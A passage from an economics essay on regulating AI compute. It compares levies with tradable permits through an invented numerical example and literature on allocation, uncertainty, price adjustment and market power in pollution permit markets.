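where P is the price of the product, c is the cost of making it, γ is the permit price, μ is the number of permits each unit requires and e is the number of free permits each unit brings in. The company pays γμ for its pollution and gets γe back, so the policy combines a charge on pollution with a subsidy for output. Customers pay less than they would under an auction and buy more. To stay under the same cap, companies have to make each unit cleaner, which raises the permit price and the total cost of the policy.

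With compute, giving developers free permits in proportion to their use can leave them no better off than if they had bought every permit. Suppose the governing body in the invented example auctions 3 billion permits and gives away the other 3 billion. If the grants are fixed, permits cost $4, the auction raises $12 billion and developers keep $12 billion. If developers instead receive half a permit for every hour they use, each hour costs them $2 plus half the price of a permit. They bid until that total reaches $6, so permits cost $8. The auction then raises $24 billion, the same amount developers would have paid for all 6 billion permits at $4.

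If the governing body gave away all 6 billion permits in this way, each extra hour used would earn another permit, so no permit price could hold use down to the cap.

Giving out permits according to another kind of output would encourage that activity. For example, developers who received permits for each unit of text they sold would have a reason to move chips from research to serving customers. That might suit a governing body that wanted slower AI development, but it would be a poor way to save energy.

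The formula in *AI Cap-and-Trade* works much like what Fischer calls a tradable performance standard. A company that uses the benchmark amount of power per FLOP receives enough allowances for everything it runs, unless the governing body has adjusted the formula. The company can gain by using less power per FLOP, but not by running fewer FLOP.

A levy can also return money according to output. In 1992 Sweden began charging large combustion plants 40 kronor per kilogram of nitrogen oxides emitted. It paid the revenue back to them in proportion to the energy they produced. Cleaner plants gained and dirtier ones lost, but the industry as a whole got its money back.

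### Spending to win free permits

Companies will spend money to get free permits, which uses up some of the permits' value. Dickson and MacKenzie (2020), in *Permit markets with political and market distortions*, model this as a contest between two large firms. The firms lobby for part of the allocation, and each gets a share of that part equal to its share of the total lobbying effort. They cite evidence that firms did compete for permits in the US Acid Rain Program and in the European Union's carbon market.

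A simplified version of the contest fits the invented example. Suppose two companies compete for all the permits, one spending k billion dollars and the other m billion. Leaving aside any power they have over the permit price, the first company's gain in billions is

24 × k/(k + m) − k

Each company raises its lobbying spending until another dollar wins only a dollar's worth of permits, which happens when both spend $6 billion. Together they spend $12 billion, half the value of the permits. With ten equal competitors, the total rises to $21.6 billion. If fixed rules settled three-quarters of the allocation, these sums would fall by three-quarters. The model is more useful for explaining why companies lobby than for predicting how much they will spend.

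Lobbying can even make the permit market more efficient. A large firm that needs permits may buy too few in order to keep the price low. Dickson and MacKenzie find that the permits large firms win by lobbying reduce this problem if those firms are all buyers, but that lobbying makes the market less efficient if they are all sellers.

Companies can also spend money just to qualify for permits. Krishna and Tan show that when the government gives import licences to traders, too many enter the business, and the cost of entry uses up the value of the licences. Selling the licences avoids this. In their model the country is better off even if corrupt officials sell the licences and keep the bribes, because that money still goes to someone. If anyone in the invented example could get an equal share of the permits by spending $1 million to set up as a compute reseller, new resellers would keep arriving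 until 24,000 of them had spent $24 billion in total.

An auction doesn't end the lobbying, since interest groups can compete for the revenue instead. *Cap-and-trade, taxes, and distributional conflict* (MacKenzie and Ohndorf, 2012) concludes that, because of this competition, policies that raise no revenue are often better for society than those that do. The conclusion depends partly on how much good the government could do with the money. This gives a governing body that auctions its permits a reason to decide early what the revenue is for.

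Companies would lobby for exemptions from a levy for the same reason they lobby for free permits. If each developer paid nothing on a fixed first portion of its compute, and those portions totaled 3 billion hours, the governing body would collect $12 billion less. The price of the next hour would still be $6, as long as every developer used more than its exempt portion. Giving away 3 billion permits in fixed grants would lose the governing body the same amount. The first large difference in who gets paid is therefore between selling permits and giving them away, rather than between permits and levies.

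## How uncertainty separates permits from levies

In the invented example, a $4 levy and a cap of 6 billion hours have the same effect because the governing body knows how much compute users want at each price. In practice, it would have to set the levy or the cap before knowing what compute would be worth to developers when they used it. If it misjudged demand, a levy would result in too much or too little compute use, while a cap would hold the amount steady and the permit price would change instead.

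The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which of these errors costs society less.

### The example with uncertain demand

Suppose every hour of compute turns out to be worth either $2 more or $2 less to users than the governing body expected, with equal chance. Demand is then either P = 14 − Q or P = 10 − Q, and the governing body has to set its policy before it finds out which.

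| Invented example, per year | Cap, high demand | Cap, low demand | $4 levy, high demand | $4 levy, low demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 6 billion | 6 billion | 8 billion | 4 billion |
| Price to users, per hour | $8 | $4 | $6 | $6 |
| Permit price or levy, per hour | $6 | $2 | $4 | $4 |
| Value of permits, or levy revenue | $36 billion | $12 billion | $32 billion | $16 billion |

To compare the two policies, the example also needs a figure for harm. Suppose the last hour under the cap does $4 of harm, which is why the governing body chose 6 billion hours, and the harm from the next hour rises by b dollars with each further billion:

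Harm from the next hour = 4 + b(Q − 6)

When demand is high, users buy 2 billion more hours under the levy than under the cap. Those hours are worth $10 billion more than they cost to supply, and they do 8 + 2b billion dollars of harm. The levy therefore comes out ahead by 2 − 2b. When demand is low, users buy 2 billion fewer hours under the levy. They lose $6 billion of value but avoid 8 − 2b of harm, so the levy is again ahead by 2 − 2b. Its average advantage, in billions of dollars a year, is

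2(1 − b)

If every hour is equally harmful, b is zero and the levy is better by $2 billion, while if b is 2, the cap is better by $2 billion. At b = 1 they tie, but neither produces the best amount of compute, which would be 7 billion hours when demand is high and 5 billion when it is low. Compute use would change too little with demand under the cap and too much under the levy.

### The general formula

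Weitzman's model is about producing something useful, such as clean air. For compute, the equivalent is restraint, measured in hours that developers give up. If q is the amount of restraint, C(q) is what it costs developers and B(q) is the benefit to society. The advantage of setting a price rather than a quantity is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

σ² is the variance of the cost of giving up one more hour, a measure of how far that cost is likely to be from the regulator's estimate. C″ is how fast that cost rises as developers give up more hours. B″ is how fast the benefit of giving up one more hour changes, and it is negative if the first hours given up avert the most harm. Weitzman wrote the same formula as two terms, σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″).

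Both terms can be derived by tracing the effects of a single surprise. Suppose giving up an hour costs developers α more than the regulator expected. Under a levy, they give up α/C″ fewer hours. To a first approximation, the money they save equals the benefit society loses, because the regulator set the levy where it expected the cost and benefit of giving up another hour to be equal. Beyond this approximation, developers save another α²/(2C″) because they cut back less when cutting back is expensive, and society loses another −B″α²/(2C″²) because the total amount of restraint now varies. Averaging over all possible surprises replaces α² with σ².

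In the example, σ² is 4, C″ is 1 and B″ is −b, so the formula gives 4(1 − b)/2, or 2(1 − b) as before. The formula is exact in this case because the lines are straight. With curved lines it holds only for small surprises, and surprises in AI may not be small. For real compute, it is therefore a better guide to which policy to prefer than to how large that policy's advantage is.

Uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula, because a regulator that misjudges the harm loses equally under either policy, as long as the harm is unrelated to developers' costs.

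A levy is riskier when users are very sensitive to price. If C″ were 0.5 instead of 1, the same $2 surprise would change compute use by 4 billion hours instead of 2 billion, and the cap would be the better choice whenever b was above 0.5. Weitzman thought that prices could be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities could, so cautious planners would often prefer quantities.

### Who gains when the price moves

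The levy brings in $32 billion or $16 billion depending on demand, an average of $24 billion, and the governing body bears the uncertainty. If it instead auctions 6 billion permits before demand is known, bidders expect each permit to be worth $4 on average, so it receives about $24 billion for certain. The permits then turn out to be worth $36 billion or $12 billion, and their holders gain or lose $12 billion.

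If the auction was competitive, a $12 billion profit is a win on a fair bet rather than rent, because anyone who expected permits to be worth more than $4 could have bid more. Bidders who dislike risk might pay only $3.80, leaving them an average profit of 20 cents a permit, or $1.2 billion in all. This average profit compensates them for taking on a risk that the governing body would otherwise have carried.

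This reasoning fails if some bidders know more than others. A cloud provider can see its customers' bookings, so it might know before the auction that demand will be high. If it buys a permit for $4 knowing it will be worth $6, the $2 difference is rent. The reasoning also doesn't apply to free permits, whose holders collect $36 billion or $12 billion without paying anything.

Cloud providers can also gain from unexpectedly high demand under a levy if chips are scarce. Suppose there are only enough chips for 6 billion hours and building more takes over a year. When demand is high, users bid the price up to $8 an hour. The governing body still collects $4 an hour and supply still costs $2, so the chip owners keep the other $2, or $12 billion in total. Weitzman pointed out that when capacity is fixed, setting a price and setting a quantity lead to nearly the same output, but the two can still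 differ in who gets the money.

### How sharply the danger rises

Some harms rise sharply once a quantity crosses a threshold. Weitzman's examples include the amount of pollution that makes a river unfit for swimming, and a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. In the rescue, it would be reckless to offer a price for flights and hope that enough pilots respond, even though ordering a fixed number might cost more than necessary.

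People who want to cap frontier compute often fear that training runs above some threshold could produce a system nobody can control. If everyone knew that the threshold lay just above 6 billion hours, a cap at 6 billion would be safe, while the $4 levy would let users exceed the threshold half the time. A $6 levy would keep them below it, but use would fall to 2 billion hours when demand was low, costing users $8 billion a year more on average than the cap.

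The argument is weaker if nobody knows where the cliff is. Suppose crossing it costs $16 billion, and it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 4 and 8 billion hours. Across that range, each extra billion hours adds a one-in-four chance of losing $16 billion, which is an expected harm of $4 an hour. Because this figure is constant, b is zero and the levy is better, even though the harm comes all at once.

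The danger may also depend more on the size of the largest training run than on total compute. If so, a separate limit on individual runs would address it more directly, and the choice between a levy and permits for the rest would depend on how harm rises with the overall pace of development. That rise is probably more gradual.

### When compute becomes more valuable and more dangerous together

The formula assumes that surprises about the value of compute are unrelated to surprises about its danger. That assumption is doubtful for AI. If someone finds a training method that gets much more capability out of each GPU-hour, developers will want more GPU-hours, and each one may also be more dangerous.

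This favours a cap. Under a levy, developers use more compute when it becomes more valuable, which would be the worst time for them to do so. In a footnote, Weitzman corrects the formula for this by subtracting the covariance of the two surprises, divided by C″. In the invented example, suppose the harm from each hour rises by h dollars when demand is high and falls by h when it is low. The levy's advantage becomes

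2(1 − b − h)

If h is 2, value and danger move by the same amount, so the best total is 6 billion hours whatever happens and whatever the value of b. The cap is then exactly right, and it is $2 billion better than the levy even if b is zero.

Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, found that plausible amounts of correlation could switch the usual recommendation from a price to a quantity, and that the opposite switch was less likely. Pizer and Prest (2016), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, object that nobody has shown that the effect matters in practice.

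Karp and Traeger (2018) find in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* that permits can beat a tax on carbon even though the damage curve is almost flat, which economists had usually taken as a strong argument for a tax. Their reasoning depends on both carbon dioxide and clean technology lasting a long time. An invention that makes emissions cheaper to cut today will also reduce them in future, so less carbon dioxide builds up and a ton emitted today does less damage. The cost of cutting emissions and the damage from them therefore fall together, which favors permits. The effect is stronger if the invention spreads slowly, because most of the future reduction is still to come.

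The same could be true of compute if the danger builds up as models and research accumulate. But a craze for AI-generated video, for example, would make GPU-hours more valuable without making them much more dangerous, and h would then be close to zero. Surprises of this kind would be more common under a cap on all compute than under a cap on frontier training, so the case for permits over a levy is stronger for training.

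Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that countries acting separately can each follow the original rule about slopes if their uncertainties are independent. With AI, the uncertainties probably wouldn't be independent, because a better training method can spread quickly from one country to another.

### Better algorithms and a fixed cap

If algorithms keep improving at a rate equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, a cap of 6 billion hours would allow as much work after one year as 15 billion hours did at the start, and as much as 96 billion after three years. To hold the amount of work constant, the governing body would have to cut the cap to about 2.4 billion hours after one year and under 0.4 billion after three. A cap in FLOP would need the same cuts. A cap in GPU-hours would need larger cuts if chips also became faster.

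A fixed levy weakens too. After three years, $4 would cover sixteen times as much work, so the charge for the original amount would have fallen to 25 cents.

Which policy weakens faster depends on how much more work developers want to do when compute becomes more efficient. If each hour in the original example did the work of two, and developers valued the work rather than the hours, the next hour would be worth 24 − 4Q to them. Without any policy they would use only 5.5 billion hours, so the cap would no longer restrict them and permits would be worthless. Those hours would do as much work as 11 billion did previously, which is more than developers did before the cap. Under the $4 levy they would use 4.5 billion hours, equivalent to 9 billion of the old hours, so the levy would now be the stricter policy.

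That happens because users in the example run out of useful projects. Real developers may not run out, and GPU-hour prices rose in 2026 even as algorithms improved. If demand keeps growing, permits become more valuable, while under a levy developers use more hours and do more work in each one.

The governing body can plan for the expected part of this progress by announcing a schedule of lower caps or higher levies. Only departures from expected progress are uncertain in Weitzman's sense. The body could also tie the cap to a measure of algorithmic efficiency, as some climate proposals tie emissions limits to economic output. Newell and Pizer, in *Indexed regulation*, compared such a cap with a fixed one for carbon dioxide and found that neither was clearly better across all countries. An index for AI would be harder to build than one based on GDP, because the developers with the best algorithms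 have good reason to keep them secret.

### Levies and caps that adjust themselves

Weitzman compared one fixed price with one fixed quantity. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that this comparison is unfair to taxes, because a government can charge a rate that rises with the expected harm. The regulator then needs to estimate only the harm, and firms take account of their own costs when they make decisions.

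In the invented example with b = 1, the governing body would charge Q − 2 dollars an hour, where Q is the number of hours bought, in billions. Users buy 7 billion hours at a levy of $5 an hour when demand is high, and 5 billion at $3 an hour when it is low. This is the best outcome in both cases, and it is worth $1 billion a year more than either the fixed levy or the fixed cap. Average revenue is $25 billion.

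With many developers, the levy rate has to depend on their total compute use, which no one knows until the end of the period. Kaplow and Shavell expect firms to learn to predict the rate, as they predict the prices of other things they buy. Pizer and Prest note that such taxes haven't appeared in practice. Kaplow and Shavell also treat harm and the cost of avoiding it as usually unrelated, but for AI the two may rise together. Heavy use would then be a sign that compute has become more dangerous, and the rate would have to climb more steeply.

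Permits can achieve the same result. *Smart Cap* (Traeger and Karp, 2021) describes permits that each allow a number of units that depends on the permit's market price. In the example, the governing body would issue 6 billion permits. If the price rose to about $5.83, each permit would cover one hour and ten minutes, and total use would again be 7 billion hours. If the price fell to $2.50, each would cover fifty minutes, and total use would again be 5 billion hours. Developers would only need to watch the permit price, rather than guess how much compute their rivals were using.

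A simpler combination, which Marc Roberts and Michael Spence analysed in 1976, adds a price floor and ceiling to a permit market. Weitzman (2018) points out in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that a well-designed combination can't do worse than a pure levy or a pure cap, because each is a special case of it. Suppose the governing body auctions 6 billion permits for $4 each and promises to sell more at $5 and buy any back at $3. When demand is high it sells another billion, and when demand is low it buys a billion back. With b = 1 this gives the ideal result, and it halves the amount permit holders gain or lose, from $12 billion to $6 billion.

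Europe's carbon market shows why a price floor could be useful. The EU issued too many permits at first and their price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and according to Christoph, the emissions covered by the market have fallen by roughly 47%. A price ceiling is harder to justify for dangerous AI. If a breakthrough made compute both more valuable and more dangerous, the governing body would be committed to selling extra permits just when it most wanted to keep to the cap.

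### Changing the policy later

The governing body will probably revise its policy as it learns more, and Pizer and Prest show that this can favour permits. It matters whether firms can save permits for later or borrow from future allocations.

Suppose in the example that b is 1 and demand turns out to be high for two years. The ideal is 7 billion hours a year, but the governing body has issued only 6 billion permits for the first year. Once it learns about the high demand, it issues 8 billion for the second year. Developers expect this and borrow a billion hours from the second year, so they use 7 billion in each. A governing body with a levy could raise it from $4 to $5 for the second year, but developers would already have used 8 billion hours in the first. In Pizer and Prest's model, permits are never worse than a tax as long as the government updates its policy for the good of society.

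Governments also change policies for worse reasons. In 2004, US officials began debating a stricter limit on sulphur dioxide that would take effect in 2010. The price of existing permits rose at once, because companies could save them for the stricter years. From 2006 regulators reconsidered the plan and opponents challenged it in court, and the price fell to zero well before 2010, whereas a tax would have stayed the same. When Pizer and Prest add this kind of political interference to their model, a tax can again work better than permits. A compute cap would face the same risk if developers expected a friendlier government to relax it.

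Weitzman reached a less favourable conclusion about saving and borrowing permits. In his model, the regulator can't revise its policy until both periods are over, and either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always beats permits that firms can move between periods. The benefit in Pizer and Prest's model comes from developers anticipating a good revision, so it disappears if no revision is possible.

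Saving permits has another drawback for compute. If developers saved 2 billion hours a year for three years, they could use 12 billion in the fourth, more than they used before the cap. The exact year of a carbon emission makes little difference, but a surge in compute use could defeat the purpose of a cap meant to prevent sudden jumps in capability.

Speculators may make permit prices more informative. In Lemoine's model (*The Informational Role of Emission Markets*, 2026), traders who know something about climate damage buy permits when they expect the government to tighten the cap. The higher price makes firms cut emissions sooner, and a cap can beat a tax even when every ton does the same damage. Other traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to damage, which makes prices more volatile and can make a tax the better policy. A compute broker that correctly predicted a tighter cap might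 therefore earn some of its profit by bringing useful information into the market.

### Developers who think the danger is small

Developers and governments may also disagree about the danger itself. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that can test an AI product on some users before deciding whether to release it to everyone. The developer bears a little of any harm the product does, but it is more optimistic about the risk than the rest of society. The taxes in the model fall on product licences rather than compute.

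Charging a developer for the harm its product causes would work if everyone agreed about the risk. But an optimistic developer expects a small bill, so it releases products that society would want to hold back. Taxing expected harm in advance works better, but the tax has to correct for the developer's private beliefs to produce the right amount of testing, and the developer can lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it is. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator does better by limiting the size of the test and then deciding whether to allow a full release. A tax could match this only if it had sudden jumps high enough to take all the revenue from any other choice.

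A compute levy avoids the first problem, because a developer owes $4 an hour however safe it thinks its model is. But optimism still affects who trains. Suppose two developers have projects worth $7 an hour, but one subtracts $2 for the damage it would suffer if its model went wrong. At $6 an hour, only the developer that ignores the risk goes ahead. Permits have the same effect, so neither policy can replace testing.

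### Whether expensive compute makes AI safer

The example assumes that less compute means less harm. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine when this is true. In their model, developers race to build a powerful AI system and divide their compute between performance and safety. A developer's performance is p = BX_p^β and its safety is

s = AX_s^α p^−θ

where X_p and X_s are the compute it spends on each, and A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety here means the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster.

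Multiplying both kinds of compute by c multiplies safety by c^(α − θβ). Using less compute therefore makes a developer safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues solved the race numerically for two identical developers and found that a higher compute price reduced the chance of disaster under exactly that condition. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, halving both kinds of compute improves the odds of avoiding disaster by 19%. If θ is 0.5, the same cut worsens them by 16%, because the lost safety research matters more than the lost performance. There is much less evidence on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does, so it is hard to say which case is closer to reality.

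They also consider subsidising compute for a single developer. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the favoured developer can win the race easily and spend the rest of its compute on safety, but a small one can make disaster more likely by intensifying the race. A fixed grant of free permits wouldn't work as this kind of subsidy, because it wouldn't lower the price of an extra hour of compute. A grant that grew with the developer's compute use would lower that price.

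## How a large permit holder can move the price

A fixed grant of free permits leaves compute use unchanged only if the company that receives it can't affect the permit price. A company with a large share of the permits can hold some back to raise the price, and a company that needs many permits can buy fewer to lower it. In his doctoral thesis on sulphur pollution in Los Angeles, *An Assessment of the Viability of Marketable Permits* (1981), Hahn worked out how this effect on the price depends on who receives the permits. He published the model as *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (1984).

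### Hahn's model

One large firm trades with many small firms that take the price as given. The regulator hands out a fixed number of free permits that last for one period. Applied to compute, suppose the large firm receives A permits and uses q of them, which are worth V(q) to it after it has paid for the compute itself. The small firms use the rest. The more permits the large firm uses, the fewer they have and the more they will pay for another, so the price p(q) rises with q. The large firm's gain is

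V(q) + p(q)(A − q)

and it does best where

V′(q) = p(q) − p′(q)(A − q)

The left side is the value of using one more permit. The right side is the marginal revenue from selling it, which is the price minus the revenue the firm loses because the extra sale lowers the price of all the other permits it sells.

Small firms use permits until the next one is worth p to them. The large firm does the same only if A − q is zero, meaning it received exactly as many permits as it would use under competition. If it receives more than that, it sells too few, and if it receives fewer, it buys too few. Its incentive to move the price depends on how many permits it trades rather than how many it uses, so even a very large user may have no reason to move it.

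### A cloud company and its small rivals

Suppose the only users in the invented example are a cloud company with its own AI lab and a group of small rivals. Each side values its next permit at 10 − 2q dollars, where q is the number it already has, in billions. Under competition each side uses 3 billion permits, and the price is $4 as before.

Now suppose the company receives all 6 billion permits. If it sells x billion, the price is 10 − 2x, so its marginal revenue is 10 − 4x. The next permit it keeps is worth 10 − 2(6 − x), or 2x − 2. Marginal revenue equals this value when x is 2, so the company sells 2 billion permits.

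| Invented example | Company receives 6 billion permits | Company receives 3 billion | Company receives none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's trade | Sells 2 billion | None | Buys 2 billion |
| Permit price | $6 | $4 | $2 |
| Company's use | 4 billion | 3 billion | 2 billion |
| Rivals' use | 2 billion | 3 billion | 4 billion |
| Loss of total value | $2 billion | $0 | $2 billion |

The company earns $12 billion whether it sells 3 billion permits at $4 each or 2 billion at $6. If it sells only 2 billion, it keeps an extra billion permits, which are worth $3 billion to it. Its rivals lose $5 billion, so the company and its rivals together lose $2 billion.

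If the company receives A billion free permits, the loss is 2(A − 3)²/9 billion dollars. Giving it 4 billion permits instead of 3 billion would cause a loss of only about $0.2 billion, so the governing body wouldn't need to know the company's needs exactly. But the 3 billion free permits that remove the distortion are worth $12 billion, which is a lot to give away to avoid a $2 billion loss. Hintermann (2015) makes the same objection to giving dominant polluters all the permits they need in *Market power in emission permit markets*.

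### A broker that uses no compute

A broker has no use for permits except to sell them. If it owned all 6 billion permits in the invented example and sold Q billion of them, it would receive Q(10 − Q) billion dollars. Selling all of them at $4 each would bring in $24 billion, but selling 5 billion at $5 each would bring in $25 billion, so the broker would let the other billion expire.

Those unused hours would have been worth $4.5 billion to users beyond the cost of the compute. But if each hour does $4 of harm, leaving them unused prevents $4 billion of harm, so society's net loss is only $0.5 billion. The broker has in effect tightened the cap and kept the extra revenue.

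Under a cap of 4 billion hours, the broker would sell every permit, because it would receive $24 billion for all 4 billion but only $21 billion for 3 billion. Withholding pays only if selling 1% fewer permits raises the price by more than 1%. With a straight demand line, that happens when the cap is loose and permits are cheap. Real developers might keep buying at high prices to stay ahead of their rivals, and withholding could then pay under a tight cap too.

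Cornering the market would also take a very large holding. If other owners used or sold all their permits, the broker in the example would profit from withholding some only if it held more than 4 billion of the 6 billion. It would also have to get them cheaply, since buying all 6 billion at an average price above $4.17 would cost more than the $25 billion it could earn. Owners who guessed its plan would hold out for nearly $5. A broker that received permits free, or bought them before anyone noticed, would have a much better chance.

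Two competing brokers with 3 billion permits each would withhold nothing, because each would want to sell about 3.3 billion, more than it has. They could restore the $5 price only by colluding.

### Several large companies

Competition also reduces the distortion among companies that use permits. Suppose the cloud company in the invented example splits into two equal companies, each with half of its AI work and 3 billion of the permits. If each decides how much to sell while taking the other's sales as given, they sell 2.4 billion in total at $5.20 each. The loss falls from $2 billion to $0.72 billion. The loss would disappear if each company received exactly as many permits as it would use under competition.

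Montero (2009) points out in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* that this model becomes unreliable when there are few small firms. In one example, two large firms would save the most money by trading half a unit of permits. The model predicts that they trade a quarter of a unit if the small firms together are as big as one large firm, but almost nothing if the small firms are negligible. In the model, each large firm hardly trades because it wants to avoid moving the price, but in reality the two could negotiate a deal. A market for frontier training permits might have very few small buyers, so the model could greatly overstate the waste.

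In a later model by Malueg and Yates, which Montero also describes, every firm is large enough to affect the permit price and submits a schedule of how much it would trade at each price. Firms still trade too little, but the shortfall shrinks as more firms join the market.

Under a treaty, the large permit holders could be countries. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, gave the United States a third of industrialised countries' permits and Russia a fifth. Montero explains that a country can influence the price even if it distributes its permits among many small firms. It can tax permit exports to raise the world price, or subsidise cleaner technology to reduce its firms' demand and lower the price. A country that buys compute permits could likewise subsidise more efficient AI training.

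### Auctions and repeated trading

Auctioning the permits doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Montero shows that a large company may do best by staying out of an auction and buying from the winners afterwards. In the invented example, the small rivals would win all 6 billion permits and then sell 2 billion of them to the company at $2 each. Rivals that expected this resale price wouldn't bid more than $2, so the governing body would collect $12 billion instead of $24 billion. Compared with a competitive auction, the company would gain $3 billion and its rivals $7 billion.

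The plan works only if the company can resist buying more permits. After its first purchase, another permit is worth $6 to the company but only $2 to its rivals, so it would gain by buying again. If the rivals expect it to do so, they will ask for more than $2 from the start.

Montero and Matti Liski found that when firms can save permits for later years, large buyers have much less power over the price than large sellers. In a numerical example in Montero's survey, a large buyer that starts with no saved permits lowers the initial price by only about 4%. A large seller that starts with all the saved permits raises it by 55%, because it can sell them gradually. The seller raises the total cost of cutting pollution by 28%, and the buyer raises it by 7%. A governing body that let companies save compute permits would therefore have more to fear from a company with a large stockpile than from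 a large buyer.

Montero also proposes an auction with rebates, which gives even a large company a reason to bid honestly. After the rebate, each bidder pays what its permits would have been worth to the other bidders. In the invented example, the small rivals could get $25 billion of value from the permits if the cloud company weren't there, and $21 billion if it took 3 billion of them, so it would pay the $4 billion difference. The rivals are too small to affect the price individually, so they would get almost no rebate and pay about $12 billion for their 3 billion permits. The permits would go to the bidders that value them most, but the governing body would receive about $16 billion rather than $24 billion.

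Rebates can vary widely. When Montero applied the method to polluters on a Chilean river, the yearly rebate was $38 for one small treatment plant and about $578,000 for a large pulp mill.

### Raising rivals' costs

In Hahn's model, the large firm cares about the permit price only because it buys or sells permits. *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) adds competition for customers to this model. If a shortage of permits raises its rivals' costs, a large firm may buy more permits or sell fewer than it otherwise would.

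Suppose the cloud company in the invented example receives the 3 billion permits that would normally remove the distortion. Suppose also that it earns $3 of extra profit for each hour of compute its rivals give up, because some of their customers switch to its AI models. It then buys another half a billion permits from them at $5 each, although its last hour of compute is worth only $3 to it directly. Its rivals are left with 2.5 billion hours.

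The same motive can also reduce waste. If the company received no permits, it would normally buy 2 billion. With the extra profit it would buy 2.5 billion, which is closer to the efficient 3 billion.

This strategy may be hard to detect from trading records. Montero gives an example in which a large firm also produces less to charge its customers more. It therefore needs fewer permits, which exactly offsets its reason to keep permits from its rivals. The permit price and the product price both end up above the competitive level, but the firm buys or sells the same number of permits as it would if it had no power over its customers.

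In the extreme case, one firm might buy every permit. *Tradable Emission Rights and Strategic Interaction* (von der Fehr, 1993) finds that two equal firms can often earn the most in total if one holds all the permits and pays the other to leave. Newcomers can't compete away the profit, because they would need permits too. This requires that firms can't operate profitably without permits and that the supply of permits is nearly fixed. A strict cap on frontier training would meet both conditions. Buying out the rival is less attractive if customers see the firms' products as very different or if costs rise steeply with size, and competition authorities could block it.

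### Evidence from pollution markets

In the US sulphur market, four firms received 43% of the permits for 1995–99, but Montero's survey found no sign that they manipulated the price. Total emissions roughly followed the path expected in a competitive market. The four firms were heavy buyers from 2000, so they had little reason to push the price up. Large buyers also sold many permits, which a firm trying to keep the price down wouldn't do. None of these tests compared permit prices with firms' actual costs of cutting pollution, so the evidence is indirect.

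RECLAIM, the Southern California market, is a more suspicious case. A permit to emit a pound of nitrogen oxides during 2000 cost an average of $2.25 when traded in 1999 and $21.11 when traded in 2000. *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices* (Kolstad and Wolak, 2003) found that power companies with plants both inside and outside the area paid more than other buyers for 2000 and 2001 permits, but not for 1998 and 1999 permits.

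Kolstad and Wolak argue that expensive permits helped these companies justify high bids in the electricity market, where one high bid could raise the price of all the electricity they sold. A company needed only a few permits for this, and the average trade did shrink from 134,000 permits in 1998 to 11,900 in 2001. The companies also ran their plants more than would have made sense if the permits were a genuine cost. Montero is not fully convinced. He asks how a company could justify always paying near the top of the price range, and suggests that power companies in a hurry may have bargained badly. If Kolstad and Wolak are right, a company can exploit a permit market without being large in it, as long as trading is thin and prices vary from deal to deal.

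Montero concluded in 2009 that permit markets showed no market power worth worrying about. Hintermann's later study of the ten largest power companies in Europe's carbon market in 2005–07 gives more reason for concern. Most of these companies had to buy permits. Unlike the buyers in Hahn's model, who want a low permit price, they could benefit from a high one because they could then charge more for electricity, even from nuclear plants that needed no permits.

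The German company RWE, for example, generated 656 million megawatt-hours over the three years. Hintermann's central estimate is that a €1 rise in the permit price raised electricity prices by €0.70 per megawatt-hour. A €1 rise would therefore have brought RWE about €460 million in extra revenue, while the roughly 40 million permits it bought would have cost €40 million more. A cloud company with chips exempt from a compute cap would be in a similar position, because it could charge the higher price for compute without buying permits.

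To find evidence beyond a motive, Hintermann looked for companies that held more permits than they needed for the entire three years. Six of the ten did, although they couldn't save leftover permits for the next period. He considered whether they were speculating on a price rise or protecting themselves against unexpectedly high emissions. Neither explanation fitted RWE or the Swedish company Vattenfall well, so he considers manipulation likely in those two cases. The ten companies produced only 29% of the market's emissions, but by April 2006, firms with about half the permits had yet to make a trade. A new compute market could be just as easy to influence in its first years.

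Investment firms and banks accounted for about 62% of trading volume in EU carbon markets in 2025, according to *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026), a notice from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. Cyprus Mail's *Financial firms drive majority of EU carbon market activity in 2025* (2026) reports that ESMA found no major concerns about market integrity. Purchases at auction are even more concentrated, with ten participants buying 90% of the permits on offer (ESMA, 2024). But banks often buy permits to deliver to polluters under contracts they have already signed. A bank that has agreed on a fixed price gains nothing by pushing the market price up before it delivers.

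Some traders profit from better information instead. *Inefficiencies of Carbon Trading Markets* (2024) finds that about 10% of firms trade more than four times as many permits as they surrender in a year. These firms tend to buy before prices rise and sell before they fall.

### Market power under a levy

Under a levy, there are no permits to corner, because anyone can use another hour of compute by paying the governing body $4. The levy would stay at $4 an hour however much compute the cloud company in the invented example used, and its rivals could still use as much as they were willing to pay for. Montero considers a tax better than free permits when large firms can move the permit price, although a well-designed auction can remove the tax's advantage.

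A company could still try to corner the compute itself by renting chips it doesn't need so that its rivals can't have them. In the example this would fail, because suppliers can always provide another hour for $2. During a chip shortage it could work until new data centres opened. A levy on hours used would not apply to the chips left idle.

A levy also doesn't stop a dominant cloud company from overcharging for compute. Suppose a single company supplies all the compute in the invented example. With a $4 levy, each hour costs the company $6, and it earns the most by selling 3 billion hours at $9. The governing body receives $12 billion and the company keeps $9 billion. Under a cap of 6 billion hours with auctioned permits, the company would sell only 5 billion hours, at $7 each. The permits would be worthless because some would go unused, as with Bhagwati's single foreign supplier, so the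 company would keep $25 billion and the governing body would get nothing. The levy protects some of the public revenue, but the company adds its own margin to it, so developers pay $9 an hour and use only half as much compute as the governing body intended.

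## How cloud companies, resellers and brokers sell compute

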